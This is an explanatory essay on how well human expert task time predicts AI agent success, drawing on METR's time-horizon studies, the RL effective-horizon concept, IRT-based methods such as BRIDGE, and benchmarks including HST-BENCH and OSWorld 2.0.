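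Because METR changed the algorithm, the solver can't just download one of these attacks and has to adapt one. After that, the solver only has to run it on a computer. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the method, which is why Rein called the task "expertise-heavy".

This also makes the task hard to place on a scale of expert time. Rein told AXRP that he thought METR had estimated how long the task takes people and hadn't timed anyone. It is fairly easy to estimate how long someone needs to make 1,023 moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but much harder to estimate how long a cryptographer needs to see how an attack could be adapted. One cryptographer might see it in an hour, and another might never see it.

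Mathematics has purer examples. The last problem of the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad supposes that a and b are positive whole numbers and that ab + 1 divides a² + b². Contestants had to prove that the result of the division is a perfect square. For example, 2 and 8 give 68/17 = 4. Only 11 of the 268 contestants got full marks, but the proof fits in a paragraph:

Suppose some pair gives a result k that isn't a perfect square. Take the pair with the smallest sum that gives this k, and call the larger number a and the other b. Rearranging the equation gives a² − kba + b² − k = 0, a quadratic in a. Its other root, c = kb − a, is a whole number. This root also equals (b² − k)/a, so it is smaller than a, and it isn't zero because k isn't a square. It can't be negative either, since the left side of c² + b² = k(cb + 1) is positive. So c and b are a pair with a smaller sum that gives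 the same k, which contradicts the choice of a and b.

Each step of the proof is ordinary school algebra. The hard part is thinking to use the second root to make a smaller pair, and counting the steps or the minutes needed to write the proof would not measure that difficulty. Contestants had four and a half hours for this problem and two others, so it would also look much shorter than METR's eight-hour tasks if measured by expert time.

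The method, known as Vieta jumping, is now a standard part of Olympiad training. A student who has learned it can solve the problem fairly quickly, and the solution probably appears many times in a language model's training data. The proof is as long as it was in 1988, but a solver who knows the method no longer has to discover most of it.

### How far ahead an agent must look

Reinforcement learning has a precise way to describe tasks that are long but need little search. The idea, which Filan recalled when he interviewed Rein, comes from *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* by Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023). They wanted to know why agents that learn by trial and error master some simulated environments and fail completely in others.

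They imagine a simple agent that chooses its next action as follows. It tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, and it repeats this m times to get an average reward. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and starts again from the new position. With A possible actions at each step, every decision requires A^k × m trial runs. The effective horizon is

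H = k + log_A(m)

for the values of k and m that make H as small as possible while still giving the agent at least an even chance of finding the best way to act throughout the episode. Since A^H = A^k × m, H measures how much searching each decision takes. In an episode of T steps, the agent makes T decisions, and each trial run takes at most T steps, so learning takes about T² × A^H steps in total. The length of the episode is only squared, while the effective horizon is an exponent.

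Suppose a game lasts 100 steps, has four possible actions and gives a point for each coin the player collects. If it is enough to look one action ahead and average 16 random continuations for each action, the effective horizon is 1 + log₄(16) = 3, and each decision takes 64 trial runs. A combination lock that also has four possible actions, but needs 20 correct ones in a row and gives no reward until it opens, is much harder. Random continuations almost never open it, so the agent has to try something like all 4^20 combinations, about a trillion. The lock's effective horizon is therefore about 20, even though its episode is a fifth as long as the game's.

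Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested the idea on 155 environments from common benchmarks, all of which involve no chance and are small enough to calculate the best actions exactly. Standard learning methods tended to succeed when the action that looked best under random play was also the best action overall, and to fail when it wasn't. Bounds based on the effective horizon also matched the performance of two widely used methods, PPO and DQN, better than earlier theoretical bounds did.

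The researchers found that the effective horizon could also predict what happens when an agent explores with a policy it has already learned instead of playing at random. An agent that already tends to turn the first 15 dials of the lock correctly has only five left to search. For the same reason, a player who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to look ahead, while a beginner who moves at random may have to look many moves ahead to see any benefit from the first one.

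## How well expert time predicts which tasks AI systems complete

Researchers can calculate an effective horizon only for small simulated environments. For ordinary work, they can use the time an expert takes to complete a task, and check how well it predicts AI success by comparing it with AI results on each task. How well it predicts success depends heavily on which tasks they compare.

### The fit on METR's tasks

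Expert time appears to predict AI success very well on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models they tested and plotted it against the logarithm of expert time. A straight line explained 83% of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.83, though their text gives about 0.80). R² ranges from 0, when a task's length doesn't help predict its average success rate, to 1, when length predicts it exactly.

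The averaging makes this figure higher than it would be for a single model. The models range from GPT-2 to o3, so a task's average mostly reflects how many generations of models can do it. Nearly all of them might manage a two-second task, but only the newest have much chance on a two-hour one. Averaging also smooths out luck in individual runs and the particular strengths of individual models. Expert time is a much less accurate predictor of whether a particular model will complete a particular task.

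The range of task lengths matters even more, because a wide range raises a correlation and METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours. For example, age predicts height very well between birth and age 18, but hardly at all among nine-year-olds.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that a task's difficulty for AI is the logarithm of its length plus some random variation. Let the lengths be spread evenly over 15 doublings, from one second to about nine hours. For length to explain 83% of the differences in difficulty, the random part must have a standard deviation of about two doublings. A one-hour task could then easily be as hard as a typical 15-minute task or a typical four-hour one. With the same amount of random variation, length explains much less over narrower ranges:

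| Range of task lengths | Doublings | Variation in difficulty that length explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 9 hours | 15 | 83% |
| 15 minutes to 4 hours | 4 | 26% |
| 90 minutes to 3 hours | 1 | 2% |

The relationship between length and difficulty is the same in every row. An R² of 0.83 is therefore good evidence that day-long tasks are harder for AI than one-minute tasks, but if two tasks each take about an afternoon, their lengths are very little help in predicting which one an AI agent will complete.

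### Working back from AI results to human time

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced BRIDGE, a method that uses item response theory (IRT) to estimate each task's difficulty from AI results alone. They reduced METR's repeated runs to one result for each model and task, counting it as a success if the model succeeded in at least half of its runs. They pooled these results with those from four other benchmarks and estimated all the difficulties together. Then they fitted a straight line between the estimated difficulties of METR's 170 tasks and the logarithm of the human times.

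The line had an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder would typically take a person about 11.5 times as long.

This is close to METR's figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because both use the same tasks and human times, and many of the same runs. METR's results in the pool also stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. BRIDGE does show that the link still holds when the method accounts for each model's strength.

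Liu and colleagues' estimates also indicate how much of a task's difficulty its length doesn't capture. METR's tasks had a discrimination of 3.92, which is very steep. A model with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 2% chance on a task one unit harder and a 98% chance on a task one unit easier. If every task were exactly as difficult as its length predicts, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 98% of 27-minute tasks and 2% of 136-minute tasks. METR's formula with a slope of 1 predicts 69% and 31%. Part of the gap exists because Liu and colleagues reduced repeated runs to a single result, which makes models look more consistent than they are. But METR's curves are also gentle because many tasks are much harder or easier for AI than others of the same length.

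Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. If the ability of the best models has grown steadily and their horizon has doubled at a steady rate, then ability must rise linearly with the logarithm of the horizon. This argument concerns the typical length of the tasks that the best model can just manage, and doesn't imply that individual tasks lie close to the line.

BRIDGE also tested the line on two other benchmarks that had some information about human times. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted the bug fixes into four time ranges, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. BRIDGE's typical estimates rose from each range to the next and matched the annotators' ranges better than the estimates GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made from the task descriptions.

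The other test used Cybench, a benchmark that lists how long the first people to solve each of its cybersecurity challenges took. R² was 0.45, and 92.3% of BRIDGE's estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time. Human times on the full benchmark run from under five minutes to over 24 hours, and estimates that accurate across the whole range should have produced a much higher R². The challenges in the comparison were probably much closer together in length, which would make the small errors less impressive.

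Leaving out the challenges that every model failed also favours the hypothesis. A challenge that people solved in ten minutes but no model solved would be good evidence against a close link, but the comparison would exclude it.

The remaining two benchmarks, GDPval (professional work tasks) and MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), had either no human times or only coarse ones, so BRIDGE estimated times from the models' results. For most of the MLE-bench competitions, it estimated that a person would need 4 to 64 hours to win a medal. Such estimates may be useful, but they can't be evidence that human time predicts AI success, because the method assumes that it does. Liu and colleagues also found that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's result. This partly confirms that AI ability has grown steadily, but the conversion into hours relies on METR's own human times.

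### When length stands in for subject matter

Long tasks often differ from short ones in more than length. HST-BENCH, the set of 753 timed tasks in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, is a clear example. It contains web search and coding tasks in five groups, with each group's upper limit five times the previous one. The researchers tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. These are the results for the largest, with the main source of the tasks in each group:

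| Human time | Search tasks completed | Main source | Coding tasks completed | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | 87.5% | PopQA and SimpleQA | 95.0% | New multiple-choice questions |
| 6 to 30 seconds | 87.5% | HotpotQA | 79.7% | MBPP |
| 30 seconds to 2.5 minutes | 68.8% | HotpotQA | 67.5% | MBPP |
| 2.5 to 12.5 minutes | 32.9% | GAIA | 27.2% | LeetCode, medium |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes | 12.5% | Humanity's Last Exam | 22.8% | LeetCode, hard |

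Success falls with each increase in task length, except for a tie between the two shortest groups of search tasks. The models also differ more on longer tasks. The smallest did about 90% as well as the largest on the shortest tasks but about 21% as well on the longest.

But in eight of the ten groups, at least 98% of the tasks come from a single source. Almost all the ten-minute search tasks are GAIA questions, and almost all the two-minute ones are HotpotQA questions. GAIA was designed to be easy for people and hard for agents, which may explain the drop between these two groups as much as the extra eight minutes do. The longest search tasks are all chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose designers also chose questions that AI models failed.

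A related problem is that HST-BENCH's human times for chemistry questions are not expert times in the usual sense. The annotators, who timed themselves, were graduates in computer science and similar fields, so they probably had to look up things that a chemist would know. For the hard LeetCode problems, the researchers used published time estimates and checked them by timing people on eight problems.

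Two comparisons in the table are between tasks that come mostly from the same source. HotpotQA supplies 88% of the second search group and 98% of the third, and MBPP supplies nearly all of the second and third coding groups. From the second group to the third, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a factor of 3.2 for search and 1.9 for coding. From the third group to the fourth, the source changes as well as the length, and the odds fall by a factor of 4.5 for search and 5.6 for coding. Longer tasks therefore seem harder even when they come from the same source, but the table as a whole overstates the effect of length.

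METR's collection has a milder version of this problem. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks:

| Set | Number of tasks | Length | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine learning research |

The short and long tasks also differ in kind. All the shortest tasks are single steps, and seven of the 14 tasks that last eight hours or more are machine learning research problems. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks. A change in the kind of task would explain this jump better than a gradual increase in length would. RE-Bench's large effect on the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 also suggests that the kind of task matters.

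The confusion is less serious in HCAST than in HST-BENCH because HCAST covers most of the range by itself. Kwa and colleagues also weight each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so 16 variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks. This stops one family from dominating the fit, but it can't show how a model would do on kinds of eight-hour work missing from the collection.

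### Tasks of similar length

Tasks of similar length can differ widely in difficulty for a given model. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5's results split evenly between tasks it consistently completed, tasks it consistently failed and tasks with mixed results. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, about two-thirds of the variation in outcomes comes from which task it was attempting, and the other third comes from chance. Length can explain hardly any of the variation between tasks, because the longest is only twice as long as the shortest.

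A much larger collection of tasks also gives a weaker correlation than METR's tasks do. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) gathered results from 17 benchmarks, covering 5,230 tasks and 497 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI with the Rasch model, the simplest form of IRT. For the 1,676 tasks with human times, they fitted a line that predicts the logarithm of the median human time from this difficulty. On held-out tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.42.

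A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. A rising straight line keeps the tasks in order of human time, so 0.42 is the correlation between ranking tasks by difficulty for AI and ranking them by human time. It doesn't measure how accurately human time predicts the success of any particular model. Krsteski and Meyer treat this comparison as a side result. Their main result, 0.40, measures how well information available before any agent attempts a task predicts its difficulty relative to the rest of its benchmark.

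The contrast with BRIDGE is even bigger than it looks, because BRIDGE's R² of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, compared with Krsteski and Meyer's 0.42. Some of this difference probably comes from the range of task lengths again. Krsteski and Meyer's predictions were wrong by a factor of about 2.4 on average, if their logarithms are natural ones. With such a weak correlation, errors that small are possible only if most of the tasks are fairly similar in length. Guessing the same typical time for every task would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.6.

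The strength of the link also varied a lot between benchmarks. When Krsteski and Meyer held out one benchmark at a time, the rank correlation averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

They also report that giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced a rank correlation of 0.52 with the estimated difficulties. This figure covers all 5,230 tasks, while the 0.42 covers only those with human times, so the two are only loosely comparable. Still, a task's benchmark seems to predict its difficulty for AI at least as well as its length does.

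Some tasks are unusually hard or easy for reasons that have little to do with the work. Krsteski and Meyer describe two bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, both from the web framework Django. Agents completed the first 9% of the time and the second 72%. In an audit, OpenAI had found that the first task's description left out necessary information, and had discussed the second as an example of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the solution in training. When the tests check for something the description doesn't mention, an agent can fail even a very short fix. A memorised solution makes a task easier for a model but doesn't reduce the time a person needs to do it.

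Filan's alternative unit, the market price of a task, did not predict which of SWE-Lancer's freelance software jobs AI systems completed. A client might pay more because a job is urgent or because few freelancers are available, and neither makes the job harder for an AI system. SWE-Lancer is only one benchmark, and all its jobs are in software, where hourly rates probably differ less than across the whole economy.

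### Software and computer screens

The largest known differences are between fields, such as the 40- to 100-fold gap between time horizons for software and visual computer use in METR's July 2025 study. An agent with a 100-minute horizon on software would therefore have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on tasks that require reading and operating a screen. If the screen horizon is 2 minutes and both slopes are 1, METR's formula predicts that the agent would complete 83% of 20-minute software tasks and 9% of 20-minute screen tasks.

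METR also found fields in which length predicted success poorly. One can still calculate a 50% horizon for those fields, but it isn't very informative. With a slope of 0.2, for example, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 61% of six-minute tasks and 39% of ten-hour tasks.

The newer *OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on 108 on-screen tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. The tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, so an agent can get partial credit.

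The researchers sorted the tasks by estimated human time and called a task hard for agents if five models scored below 0.3 on average, out of a maximum of 1. The percentages they report fit only small whole numbers of tasks, shown in the last column:

| Estimated human time | Share hard for agents | Tasks this corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% | 29 of 38 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% | 35 of 61 |
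| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% | 4 of 9 |

Longer tasks were harder for agents, but many short ones were hard too, and only one of the nine short tasks (11.1%) was easy. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to tasks that depend on quick perception. On a travel booking site, for instance, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving. A person can close it easily, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. This explanation is plausible for that task, but nine tasks are too few to establish how often short screen work is hard for agents, since each one accounts for 11 percentage points.

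Human time seems to have predicted the number of steps agents took better than it predicted how well they performed. Agents used at most 150 steps on 20.8% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, and they used 301 to 450 steps on 18.9% of the short tasks and 42.9% of the long ones. These percentages don't fit groups of 9 and 38 tasks, so the researchers may have counted differently here, and the pattern may not be right.

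Task length looks more important if only complete success counts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in *OSWorld 2.0*'s comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. Partial scores stayed much higher. This may be partly because longer tasks have more details to get right, and one mistake is enough to lose full marks.

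These results suggest that the gap between software and screen work persisted into 2026. A model that completes under a quarter of tasks shorter than 45 minutes has a 50% horizon well below 45 minutes on OSWorld 2.0, whereas METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, the version before Opus 4.7. However, the benchmarks differ in more than their use of screens, because OSWorld 2.0's designers deliberately included difficulties such as conflicting information and instructions that change partway through.

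### Messy tasks

Features like these may also explain some of the differences within software. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are meant to capture how difficult real-world work differs from test questions. They include whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the agent is working. For example, repairing a program that comes with a complete set of tests is less messy than repairing a live service that the engineer can restart only a few times and whose data users keep changing.

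Longer tasks may also tend to be messier, so comparing raw success rates on messy and tidy tasks can't separate the effect of messiness from that of length. Success on each kind of task has to be compared with the rate expected for its length. For example, suppose an agent is expected to complete half of all one-hour tasks, but it completes 65% of the tidy ones and 35% of the messy ones. Length can't explain that 30-point difference. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks even after allowing for length. In the records of failed runs, they also noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to search for relevant information.

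One objection is that the ratings are subjective. Whether a task is novel depends on what the rater has seen before, and two people could disagree about how much change makes an environment dynamic. Raters who already know which tasks agents fail might be more likely to call those tasks messy, which would create the relationship they are looking for. Having a second set of raters score the tasks without seeing the AI results could test for this. Adding up 16 factors also treats them as equally important, though a changing environment might matter far more than limited resources.

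Even reliable ratings wouldn't prove that messiness caused the failures. *OSWorld 2.0* examines causes more directly. For each run by three models, it records whether the agent reached each of ten listed difficulties and handled it, reached it and failed because of it, or never reached it. This still requires judgment, but it separates failures caused by a changing environment, for example, from runs that had already gone wrong before anything changed. Scores were lowest on tasks that required agents to infer unstated information, keep track of many items, resolve conflicts between sources or respond to changes. Only ten of the 108 tasks involved a changing environment, so the result for that difficulty is less certain than the others.

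In METR's data, messiness affected how well models performed more clearly than how fast they improved. Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a less messy group and found similar trends over time in both, with no sign that progress on the messier group had levelled off. If messiness made horizons four times shorter and both groups doubled every seven months, models would reach any given horizon on messy tasks 14 months later than on tidy ones. But METR scores all of these tasks automatically, even the messier ones, so the comparison can't show whether progress is equally fast on work where people have to judge the result.
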